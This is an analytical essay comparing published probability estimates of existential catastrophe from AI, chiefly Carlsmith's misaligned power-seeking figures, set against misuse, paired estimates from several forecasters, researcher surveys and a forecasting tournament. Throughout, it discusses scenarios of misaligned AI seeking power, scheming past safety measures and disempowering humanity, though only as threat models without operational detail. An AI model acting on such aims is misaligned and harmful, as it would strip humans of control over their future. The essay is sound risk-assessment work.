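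The new figure is still for misaligned, power-seeking AI. In the introduction, the note follows the 5% estimate for scenarios in which all six premises are true. In the section on probabilities, Carlsmith describes the figure as his overall probability of existential catastrophe "from power-seeking AI by 2070", which seems closer to the second row of the table above. Either way, he was revising a figure that excluded misuse, and nothing in the note suggests that he had started to include it.

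Faster AI progress than Carlsmith had expected can't easily account for the whole increase. If premise 1 were certain and the others stayed the same, the product would be 7.9%, and adding one or two points for cases outside the premises would still leave it under 10%. Even with premises 1 and 2 both certain, the product is only 9.9%. So Carlsmith had probably become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or about the cases his premises miss. Faster progress could have contributed indirectly by leaving less time to learn how to build safe systems.

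Anyone who thinks that APS systems already exist or soon will can't use Carlsmith's 5% unchanged, because it includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070. By the same arithmetic, his 2021 numbers imply a risk of about 8% for someone who is sure of premise 1.

"Over 10%" also has no upper limit, so it could describe an estimate of 11% or 30%. Quoting it as "10%" presents a minimum as a central estimate.

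### Small groups with obedient AI

The day after Carlsmith posted the report on the forum, Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, asked whether it mattered much that the one taking over was an AI. The report lists eleven factors that could help a misaligned system gain power, including hacking, money, secrecy and control of automated factories. Belfield thought ten of them would apply equally well to a small group of people with advanced AI. He asked whether the text would read any differently if "power-hungry small group" replaced every use of "PS-misaligned AI system", Carlsmith's term for one that seeks power in unintended ways.

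If Belfield is right, much of Carlsmith's case for premise 5 also supports a risk that his estimate excludes. The routes from having powerful AI to controlling the world are largely the same, whether the AI is pursuing its own aims or its owner's. The two risks differ in how they begin. A takeover by the AI requires an alignment failure that developers don't catch, while a takeover by a person requires one of the world's many ambitious people to have access to a capable system.

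Carlsmith replied on 1 May 2021 that he was "definitely concerned about misuse scenarios too" but had wanted to focus on misalignment. He said that how to weigh the two against each other seemed like a big question, and he mostly left it for another time. He mentioned one practical difference, that misalignment makes certain kinds of technical work more relevant.

Carlsmith knew about power concentration, took it seriously and left it out of the 5% on purpose, so readers can't infer from the report that he thought its probability was negligible.

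### Cases on the border

Carlsmith also told Belfield that the line between misuse and misalignment can get blurry. Two weeks later, a commenter called reallyeli gave a good example. In this scenario, alignment is easy for anyone who takes ordinary care, but powerful AI is also easy to build, and a "crazy teenager" who takes no precautions builds a misaligned APS system in a basement.

The right category depends on what the teenager wanted:

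- If the teenager wanted to destroy the world and the AI did so, this is misuse.
- If the teenager wanted the AI to make money and it took over the world instead, this is misaligned takeover. It still falls outside the six premises, because premise 3 is false in a world where safe systems are easy to build. It belongs in the slightly broader estimate of 6% to 7%.
- If the teenager realised that the AI would probably seize power, didn't want it to, and switched it on anyway, the answer is less obvious. Carlsmith says in a footnote that he counts such cases as unintended, although he admits that this "isn't particularly principled".

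An investigator who found the basement afterwards might not be able to tell these cases apart, but someone estimating total AI risk wouldn't need to, because all of them count toward the total.

A similar problem arises when an AI system's designers and users want different things. Carlsmith defines misalignment by what the designers intend. Suppose an AI company trains its model to refuse to help with coups, and a colonel talks it into helping with one. Taken literally, the definition could make this misaligned behaviour, if the fault lies in the model's objectives. But the coup is also a clear case of AI empowering people in the wrong way, which Carlsmith excludes. Two forecasters could both use his definitions carefully and still classify this coup differently.

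Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system could gain influence by empowering politicians, companies, dictators or terrorists. If the system was using a dictator for its own ends, this would still be misaligned takeover, even if it looked from the outside like an ordinary dictatorship using advanced software.

Gradual loss of control raises a different difficulty, because it may be unclear whether anybody intended it. The reviewer who gave premise 1 a probability of 30% brought up Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which copies of human brains running on computers come to dominate the economy. The reviewer asked whether humanity would count as disempowered in a similar world where the machines had learned to imitate people. Carlsmith replied in the Open Philanthropy document that it could be an edge case, and that a long series of voluntary trades that benefited both sides could leave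 people in a world that most of them wouldn't have wanted on reflection. He thought such cases could well matter in practice.

His estimate may therefore include a little of the risk from the gradual route, though probably not much. The six premises wouldn't cover a slow loss of power to AI systems that did what the firms using them wanted. They might cover an automated company that began to pursue aims its owners didn't intend, because Carlsmith allows an APS system to consist of many smaller programs working together.

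### Whether to estimate one route alone

Carlsmith's remark about technical work is a good reason to estimate the risk of misalignment separately. A grant-maker, such as his employer at the time, might be deciding whether to fund research on detecting AI systems that hide their aims. The value of that research depends heavily on the chance of misaligned takeover. It would do little to stop a general whose AI was perfectly obedient, and research that made AI more obedient might even help the general. The grant-maker would learn very little from a figure for total AI risk about how much of the danger this work could remove.

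A narrow claim is also easier to argue about. Shah and the reviewer could say which of Carlsmith's steps they disagreed with and by how much. A single set of six premises probably could not cover a designed plague, a coup and a slow loss of economic power. An estimate of total AI risk would have to rest on several arguments, some about politics and biology, and an author who knows one subject well may have little to say about the others.

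In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on 2 June 2021, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, asked Carlsmith to also estimate existential risk from AI overall and from all causes. He recommended that anyone writing about a specific existential risk do the same, for reasons including that the figures would help people choose which risks to work on and make forecasters easier to compare. Some people are more optimistic than others about everything, which affects their estimate of a single risk more than the share of total risk they assign to it.

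His other reason applies directly to the border cases. An author can lower an estimate of "existential risk from misaligned AI" without the world being any safer, just by defining the term narrowly and so moving some catastrophes into the wider category of AI risk. Wei Dai worried that this could give readers a false sense of security, and thought that a wider estimate beside the narrow one would reduce the problem. The thread contains no reply from Carlsmith.

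The colonel's coup shows how this could happen without anyone meaning to mislead. If one forecaster calls it misalignment and another calls it misuse, their misalignment-only estimates will differ even if they agree completely about what is likely to happen and so give the same estimate of total AI risk.

Wei Dai's request seems reasonable, and it wouldn't have required a second report. Carlsmith was willing to add a percentage point or two for cases outside his premises, though he called the adjustment unprincipled. He could have given a similarly rough guess at the total. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, gave both kinds of figure. Without a total from Carlsmith, some readers used his narrow figure in its place, though it's fair to object that people might have quoted a rough total and ignored the number he had argued for.

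This began about seven hours after Wei Dai's comment, when the researcher Ryan Carey wrote in the same thread that Carlsmith and three other sources were all at "about a 3% estimate of AI risk", compared with about 30% for AI safety researchers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agreed that there was "at least a 5% chance of catastrophic risk from AI by 2070", though he thought the number was much too low. His sentence follows from Carlsmith's estimate, but it omits that the 5% was for only one kind of catastrophe.

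Carlsmith himself used the shorter label in a May 2023 essay about how people react to new AI models, where he introduced the subject as "existential risk from misaligned AI (hereafter: 'AI risk')". A reader who sees "AI risk" later in the essay without that definition in mind, and remembers that Carlsmith puts it at over 10%, could easily mistake the figure for his estimate of total risk from AI.

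## Paired estimates: how much other causes add when one person gives both figures

If one person gives 10% for misaligned takeover and another gives 20% for total AI risk, the difference may only mean that the second person is more pessimistic. Having both figures from the same person at the same time helps show how much other causes add. Few people have published both. Eli Lifland did in 2022 when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, and his figure for misaligned takeover covers the same six premises as Carlsmith's 5%.

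### Lifland's review

Lifland gave the premises these probabilities:

0.65 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.30

He agreed with Carlsmith about the first and last premises but was more pessimistic about the four in between, so his result is almost six times Carlsmith's. He then predicted roughly 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not it fits the premises. That is 1.2 to 1.3 times his estimate for catastrophes that do fit them.

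The extra 5 to 10 percentage points may not all be for misuse, because they also have to cover misaligned takeovers outside the premises. Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for those takeovers. If Lifland allowed the same, 3 to 9 points would be left for dictators, terrorists and gradual harm. But a point or two was 20% to 40% of Carlsmith's 5%, and the same share of Lifland's 30% would be 6 to 12 points, which could account for the whole gap. Lifland didn't divide the gap himself, but the right figure for these takeovers is probably somewhere in between, because he was more confident of premises 2 and 3 and so left less room for takeovers that break them.

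Lifland also thought the report's method made people too optimistic. Someone working through the six premises tends to picture a particular AI system and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But the world is only safe once nobody, anywhere, will deploy a system that would. Lifland compared this to a board game where a good player works toward a position that almost guarantees a win, and he wanted forecasters to ask how likely humanity is to reach such a position.

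Carlsmith replied that the chance of a near-ideal future was too broad a question, because he would have to estimate the chances that people misuse aligned AI with bad results, that the future is merely mediocre, and that a catastrophe unrelated to AI occurs. He said all of these were outside the report's scope. Lifland agreed that dangers unrelated to AI were out of scope, but still thought it important to know which states of the world would be stable enough to prevent even the obvious catastrophes.

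### Christiano's overlapping figures

In April 2023, Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for several things people might mean by a really bad outcome from AI. He did this largely because some people had misinterpreted a few numbers he gave on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
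| Systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows later | 7% |
| **Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| Because of a takeover | 11% |
| For other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI** | **46%** |

The three figures in bold overlap. The 11% for takeovers that kill most people is part of both the 22% and the 20%, so adding those two would count it twice. To reach 46%, Christiano took the 22% for takeover, added only the 9% for mass death from other causes, and then added 15% for futures that go wrong in some other way:

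22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

This last 15% covers things like a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or "driving ourselves crazy" with new technology. It is separate from the 15% for humans building AI that takes over.

The broad figure is 2.1 times the 22% for takeover and 3.1 times the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build. Christiano said that the 15% was the only one of his guesses even related to his job, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring to it.

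Even the ratio of 2.1 probably overstates how much other AI causes add. Christiano expected AI to speed up technological change, and thought there was a good chance that something else would then kill people. He wouldn't call that dying "from AI", and he didn't say how much of the extra 24 points he would blame on AI, so his total AI risk could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. The 9% may also include some disasters that humanity could recover from, because by "most humans" he meant more than half. He admitted in the comments that he had loosely equated this with extinction.

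He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. Those differences are larger than the gap between Lifland's two estimates.

One reader of the post had made the mistake Christiano was trying to prevent. The reader put the chance of humanity ruining its future at 80% to 90%, and had thought Christiano's number was closer to 20% than to 50%. The disagreement seemed to be 60 or 70 points, but was about 40 when they compared the same outcome.

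Another commenter replied with a breakdown in which misuse is the only difference between the narrow and broad figures. The commenter set aside a third of the probability for futures that fit none of the categories. Within the rest, misuse had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Failing that, there was a 40% chance that AI would take over the world before anyone solved alignment:

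takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%

misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 7%

This matches the commenter's own totals of 24% for takeover and 31% for "doom", a ratio of 1.3. The 10% was hardly more than a guess. The commenter knew of no particularly strong argument for any one misuse catastrophe, but expected AI to be very good at designing weapons. The ratio also ignores the third of the probability that the commenter had set aside. If a quarter of that third were catastrophes without a takeover, the ratio would rise to 1.6.

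### Wildeford's list of futures

Also in 2023, the forecaster Peter Wildeford divided the possible states of the world at the end of 2100 into seven:

- 73%: the world looks broadly as it does now, with no explosive economic growth and no existential disaster.
- 9%: a misaligned AI acting on its own initiative controls the world.
- 6%: the future is good for humans but includes some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds.
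- 5%: people align AI and have a really great future.
- 4%: a dictatorship controls the world, after somebody deliberately misused AI to set it up.
- 1%: a misaligned AI has killed everyone.
- 2%: everyone is dead for some other reason, which might be another AI scenario, nuclear war or a pandemic.

The categories don't overlap, so the sums are simple. Misaligned AI comes to 10%. Adding the dictatorship gives 14%, or 1.4 times as much.

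Whether to also count Wildeford's 6% is partly a moral question. It covers futures that are good for humans but in which civilisation permanently abuses huge numbers of conscious digital minds. Someone who thinks only about human welfare would leave it out, but such a civilisation has arguably wasted its potential, which would make this an existential catastrophe. Counting the 6% and all of the 2% would bring the total to 22% and the ratio to 2.2.

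Wildeford also saw a 28% chance that what he called "minimal menace AI", if people built it by 2070, would lead to an existential catastrophe within the following hundred years. This higher figure doesn't belong in the comparison because it assumes that the AI exists and also covers much of the next century. He described all these forecasts as very tentative.

### Lower estimates of misalignment

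Lifland, Christiano and Wildeford all gave misaligned AI at least a 10% chance of taking over. A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 gave it much less, by multiplying the chances that each of five safeguards would fail:

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026

A blogger's review combined five probabilities to get 2.6%: that people build superintelligent agents, that ordinary training doesn't align them, that further research doesn't either, that no near miss persuades people to shut the AI down, and that the AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone. The blogger called this figure "my p(doom)" and defined it as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The blogger then gave a probability of maybe 8% that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future.

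The two estimates add up to a little over 10%, about four times the narrow figure of 2.6%. A list of p(doom)s that included the 2.6% without its definition would leave out about three quarters of the risk this person believes in.

A commenter in another discussion weighted the risks similarly, giving 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI after safety measures and about 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy. If all of this counted as existential catastrophe, the total risk would be 4 to 5 times the takeover risk. But countries have lost democracy and regained it, so some of the 40% probably doesn't count.

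### Two surveys of researchers

The largest source of evidence is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among the ways it might have happened. Their answers can be compared even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, because someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both attribute half of the risk to misalignment.

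Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and humanity permanently loses all of its influence. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. The remaining options were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

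The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. Total AI risk would then be twice the risk from misalignment, which matches Jacob Hilton's view that misalignment accounts for around half of the total.

The categories don't quite match those other people used. "Other scenarios", which had a median of 20%, may include some misaligned AI. The war scenario includes nuclear wars that would not have happened without AI, which Ord would presumably have put under nuclear war. Reclassifying either would bring the ratio below 2. But the scenario about easy-to-measure goals could happen gradually and leave people with some power, so Carlsmith's premises wouldn't cover all of it. Someone who gave the three scenarios 50% in total, including 10 points for easy-to-measure goals, would have a ratio of 2.5 if that scenario were left out.

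Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one person. A respondent who gave 70% to misuse had at most 30% left for misalignment, so that person's total risk was at least 3.3 times their misalignment risk. For a respondent who gave 70% to the single hostile system, the total was at most 1.4 times the misalignment risk. Respondents weren't confident in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

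For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both were about the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was that humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety, and in the second, that AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

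The two figures are not a narrow estimate and a total, because neither question covers AI that does what a malicious person wants. Most respondents who explained a higher answer to the question about intentions said that research might succeed and still not help, for instance because companies might ignore it or apply it badly. Some people gave a higher number for the question about research, which would be impossible if one category contained the other. One of them thought a massive research effort could also fix failures of coordination, including ones that might lead to nuclear war.

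One respondent did come close to giving a pair. This person answered 56% to the question about intentions, reading it as being about AI doing things that are bad for the future overall. The respondent noted that the people deploying AI may themselves want something bad, and said the answer on a literal reading would be more like 38%. The broader estimate is about 1.5 times the literal one.

The two surveys also show the risk of comparing figures from different people. An organiser of the 2020 survey reported that its respondents gave a median of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. That is a third of the median for Bensinger's question about intentions, which covers fewer causes. The organiser noted that the broader question should have received higher answers. The two surveys worded the outcome somewhat differently, but the gap is more likely due to different people replying.

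Bensinger was also the commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* who had guessed in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his question about research. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations, 11 (58%) did. He thought that the field had partly changed since 2017 and that the result cast some doubt on his original guess.

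### A forecast that states its scope

In September 2022 Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland helped to start, published an estimate of a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". That condition excludes futures in which some other disaster strikes before anyone builds APS-AI, the kind of AI system that Carlsmith described.

Eleven forecasters gave answers ranging from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. The five forecasters who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, had a group estimate of 14%.

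The same forecasters gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. Lifland explained in a footnote that this figure included any existential catastrophe caused by AI. He said the wider scope made a "non-negligible" difference to his own answer, though he still gave most weight to misaligned takeovers.

Dividing 38% by 25% gives 1.5, but much of that comes from the different conditions. The 38% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, whereas the 25% allows for the possibility that nobody builds dangerous AI this century. The group put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 73%. If the 38% applied to all AGI developed by then, the overall risk would be:

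0.73 × 0.38 ≈ 0.28

That is only 1.1 times the figure for misaligned takeover. The calculation is rough, because AGI that arrives after 2070 might be safer and the 38% estimate has no end date for the catastrophe. It still shows that a difference in conditions can look like a large contribution from misuse.

Lifland's personal forecast at the time was a 35% chance of AI takeover by 2100. 35% was also the bottom of the range he had given for all AI catastrophes when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. A reader who saw both figures could easily think they were estimates of the same risk.

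### Pairs that differ in something else

Some people have published two figures that differ for reasons other than the causes they cover. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, Liam Robins (2026) gives 42.22% as his own impression, or "inside view", and 17.42% as his all-things-considered view. The first figure is 2.4 times the second because of how much weight he gives his own reasoning, so the gap can't be used to estimate how much misuse adds to the risk.

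In other pairs, the two figures cover different outcomes and time periods. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A critic who thought those figures were too close together gave 60% and 10%. The critic's gap is larger because they believe AI can ruin the future without killing everyone soon. It doesn't indicate whether people or AI systems would be responsible.

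More recently, in episode 50 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would require very little of it. He said he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well. He also thought that if AI systems are aligned, what matters most is who controls them and sets their rules. This suggests that he still takes power concentration seriously, but he didn't give a number for it in the episode.

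In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't separate misaligned AI from other causes. When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 chose human takeovers that rely on AI, while opinion leaned slightly against more work on misaligned takeover. These answers don't necessarily mean that they now consider misuse the larger risk. People may want to fund a smaller risk because others have neglected it, and one critic pointed out that widely read memos at the event had promoted the subject of human takeovers.

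### Is there a common ratio?

The table shows the pairs whose figures are at least roughly comparable. It leaves out Samotsvety's forecasts, because their conditions differ, and the medians from Bensinger's survey, because neither is an estimate of total AI risk.

| Who | Date | Narrow figure | Broad figure | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median respondent to Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | Half of AI risk | All AI risk | Not applicable | 2 |
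| One respondent to Bensinger | May 2021 | 38%, literal reading | 56%, broader reading | 18 points | 1.5 |
| Lifland | 2022 | 30%, six premises | 35–40%, any AI catastrophe | 5–10 points | 1.2–1.3 |
| Christiano | April 2023 | 22%, AI takeover | 46%, future ruined after powerful AI | 24 points | 2.1 |
| Commenter replying to Christiano | 2023 | 24%, AI takeover | 31%, takeover or misuse | 7 points | 1.3 |
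| Wildeford | 2023 | 10%, misaligned AI | 14%, adding AI dictatorship | 4 points | 1.4 |
| Blogger reviewing *If Anyone Builds It* | 2025 | 2.6%, misaligned AI | About 10%, adding other uses of AI | About 8 points | About 4 |

No common ratio is defensible, because the ratios run from 1.2 to about 4 and several would change a lot if someone drew the categories differently. Averaging them would also mix different quantities, since Christiano's broad figure includes disasters he wouldn't blame on AI, while the commenter's adds only misuse.

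The people in the table aren't a fair sample either, because someone who thinks misuse is negligible has little reason to publish a second number. Published pairs therefore probably make the gap look larger than it is for most people. The estimates aren't fully independent, because the commenter had just read Christiano's figures and remarked on how similar the two sets were. Most of the estimates date from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents could do much of the work that now worries people.

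The differences in percentage points are less scattered than the ratios. Four of the six are between 4 and 10 points, although the narrow figures in those four rows range from 2.6% to 30%. With so few cases, this could be chance. But it makes sense that someone's estimate of misuse wouldn't rise in proportion to their estimate of misalignment, because the two risks depend on different things. A person who comes to think that alignment is twice as hard has no reason to think that a dictatorship built on AI is twice as likely. If anything, it would be less likely, because obedient AI would be harder for a dictator to get.

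Multiplying a takeover estimate by a ratio to get total risk can also give impossible results. Applying Christiano's 2023 ratio to his recent three-year figure of about 50% would give a total of 105%. Doubling Ord's estimate of one in ten, based on the typical ratio of 2 in the 2020 survey, would exceed his total for all causes.

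## Forecasting tournaments: narrow figures set beside AI extinction forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large group of forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction. When it published the AI results, it put Ord's one in ten and Carlsmith's 5% beside them in a table. It is hard to tell from the table whether skilled forecasters think Ord and Carlsmith are too pessimistic, because the forecasters answered a question about different causes and a different outcome from those in the two estimates.

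### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. The other 80 were experts on subjects related to existential risk, including about 30 AI experts.

The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers also had superforecasters and experts debate and try to persuade each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, though they had 59 questions to cover.

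Tournament organisers cannot wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback". The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. Participants could also win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

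The medians for AI were as follows. "Extinction" includes a fall in world population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humans die within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
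| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others.

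Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. These lower estimates would matter a good deal if people who predict others' opinions well also predict the distant future well, but nobody knows whether they do. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

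### Whether misuse counted

The organisers asked how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date. The question did not specify the AI system's goals or whether it was following anyone's instructions.

The rules for deciding whether AI had caused an extinction have no such condition either. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same institute, restates the tournament's definition in a footnote. AI had to be "the direct or proximate cause of the deaths", which covers any event that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without AI's substantial involvement in the year before it.

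This rule therefore counted extinction caused by misuse. If a cult designed a virus with an AI model's help, could hardly have managed without it, and released the virus six months later, the resulting extinction would count as due to AI, even though the model did exactly what the cult asked. So would extinction caused by a general using drones that followed orders.

The one-year limit leaves out some misuse. A government might use AI to design a virus, store it for five years and then cause extinction by releasing it in a war. This might not count if AI had no important part in the war. But the limit applies equally to misaligned AI, so it doesn't turn the question into one about misalignment.

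It is less clear how many forecasters had misuse in mind. Each team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes these summaries at length. Some of the arguments about catastrophe involve people using AI. One team worried that overconfident armed forces would build AI into their strategic planning and so make nuclear war more likely. Another listed the use of AI in already dangerous areas, such as war, nuclear material and pathogens.

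The arguments about extinction mostly concern an AI system's goals. Several teams thought AI would have no reason to hunt down people in remote places. One argued that an AI that attacked humanity would ignore isolated tribes, just as it would ignore raccoons, because neither could threaten it. This is a sensible argument against extinction through misaligned AI, but a weak one against extinction caused by a cult that uses AI to try to kill everyone. If forecasters rejected AI extinction mainly for reasons like this, they may not have thought much about the misuse they were supposed to include.

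Some forecasters may not have read the rules closely. One participant complained afterwards of "really dumb answers", such as a higher probability that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050. One superforecaster thought that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over the 59 questions. The 0.38% and 3% are therefore nominally estimates of extinction from AI by any route, but the forecasters may have given misuse less weight than the wording called for. Reciprocal scoring wouldn't have corrected this, because if most participants pictured a rogue AI, forecasters would have scored well by predicting answers based on that same assumption.

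### What the organisers' footnotes flag

In the comparison table, the row for AI extinction by 2100 lists the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% beside Ord's 10%, Carlsmith's 5% and several other estimates. The organisers note some of the differences in footnotes. In one, they explain that Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is "strictly broader" than the tournament's definition of extinction and that his period ends in 2120 instead of 2100, so his estimates are "not directly comparable". In another, they warn that the other forecasts may use different definitions or dates.

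The footnotes include no warning about the difference in causes. The one for Ord's 10% gives only his label, existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence". A reader who already knows that the tournament counted misuse could work out the difference from the word "unaligned". Readers have even less to go on in the footnote to Carlsmith's 5%, which describes the outcome as existential catastrophe and doesn't mention misaligned or power-seeking AI.

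Other estimates in the same row are narrow too:

| Estimate | Probability | Period ends | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The philanthropic Future Fund | 5.8% | 2070 | Loss of control of AGI |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | 1.9% | 2100 | An AI "failure-mode" |
| Fodor | 0.0005% | 2120 | Unaligned AI |
| A survey by Sandberg and Bostrom | 5% | 2100 | "Superintelligent AI" |

Only the Sandberg and Bostrom survey's wording clearly allows for a superintelligent system that kills everyone on somebody's orders. The outcomes also differ, since the Future Fund's figure is for extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential, while the Metaculus figure is for the death of more than 95% of people.

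The difference in dates is small by comparison. If the superforecasters' risk were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, extending the period to a hundred years would raise their figure from 0.38% to about 0.49%. Matching Carlsmith's period would lower it, because his ends thirty years before the tournament's.

When the figures are quoted outside the organisers' table, even the differences the organisers flagged are easy to lose. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, with about ten percentage points of it from transformative AI. Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, and he attributed the AI share to unaligned AI specifically. The paper also uses the superforecasters' 0.38% for one of its scenarios.

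Hadshar also writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree that extinction risk from AI is roughly ten times the risk from nuclear weapons, but their figures give different ratios. Ord's estimates are 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, a ratio of 100. The superforecasters' are 0.38% and 0.074%, a ratio of about five. The ratios also measure different things, since a nuclear war that AI made possible could count toward the tournament's AI question, whereas Ord would presumably have put it under nuclear war.

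A comparison that uses only the tournament's own results has a similar problem. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey that asked them to assume AGI had arrived by 2070. Their median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 1%, while the same people's median for extinction from AI, without that assumption, was 0.225%. Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI. But the survey question was about "the probability of human extinction", with no cause given. In the main tournament, without assuming AGI, the superforecasters had also put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%. Some or even all of the increase could therefore come from including other causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The respondents may have taken the question to be about AI, since it began with AGI, and in that case Hadshar is right.

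### Wider causes and a narrower outcome

Ord's outcome is "strictly broader" than the tournament's, which by itself would make his figure higher even if everyone agreed about AI. But he probably counts fewer causes, as Carlsmith certainly does, and that would make his figure lower. The definitions alone therefore don't establish that Ord's figure should be higher than the tournament's.

Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, and suppose that none of the catastrophes below overlap:

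| By 2100 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI causes extinction | 1% | 3% |
| Misaligned AI takes over for good but people survive | 6% | 1% |
| People cause extinction with obedient AI | 1% | 3% |
| People set up a permanent dictatorship with obedient AI | 2% | 2% |
| **Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI** | **7%** | **4%** |
| **Extinction from AI, as in the tournament** | **2%** | **6%** |
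| **Total AI risk** | **10%** | **9%** |

Ana's misalignment-only estimate is more than three times her answer to the tournament's question, while Ben's misalignment-only estimate is lower than his answer to that question. They still almost agree about total AI risk, and neither has made a mistake.

Both kinds of estimate include extinction through misaligned AI, so this cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

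tournament figure − misalignment-only figure = extinction through misuse − takeover with survivors

For Ana that is 1 − 6, or −5 points. For Ben it is 3 − 1, or +2 points. Neither of a person's figures limits the other, and which should be larger depends on what the person thinks about these two possibilities. Each figure is a lower limit on total AI risk over the same period, because the total includes everything in both (except the unusual case where fewer than 5,000 people survive and humanity later recovers).

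Christiano's 2023 estimates are a real case in which the corrections nearly cancel. He gave 22% for AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying, but only 11 percentage points of each cover outcomes in which both happen. His questions also differ somewhat from the tournament's.

For most people who worry mainly about misaligned AI, the difference in outcome probably matters more than the difference in causes. Ord thought that an AI in control might well keep people around, and Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than half. Deliberately killing all but 5,000 people would also be hard, whether for an AI, a dictator or a terrorist. Ord's and Carlsmith's figures would therefore tend to be higher than the answers each would give to the tournament's question, but this depends on their beliefs about survivors and doesn't follow from the definitions alone.

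One reader of Hadshar's post supposed that if the organisers had asked about existential catastrophe, the forecasts would have fallen between those for extinction (0.38% among superforecasters) and those for catastrophe (2.13%). This may be roughly right, but it isn't guaranteed, because a permanent takeover in which 95% of people live out their lives would be an existential catastrophe but would count toward neither of the tournament's outcomes.

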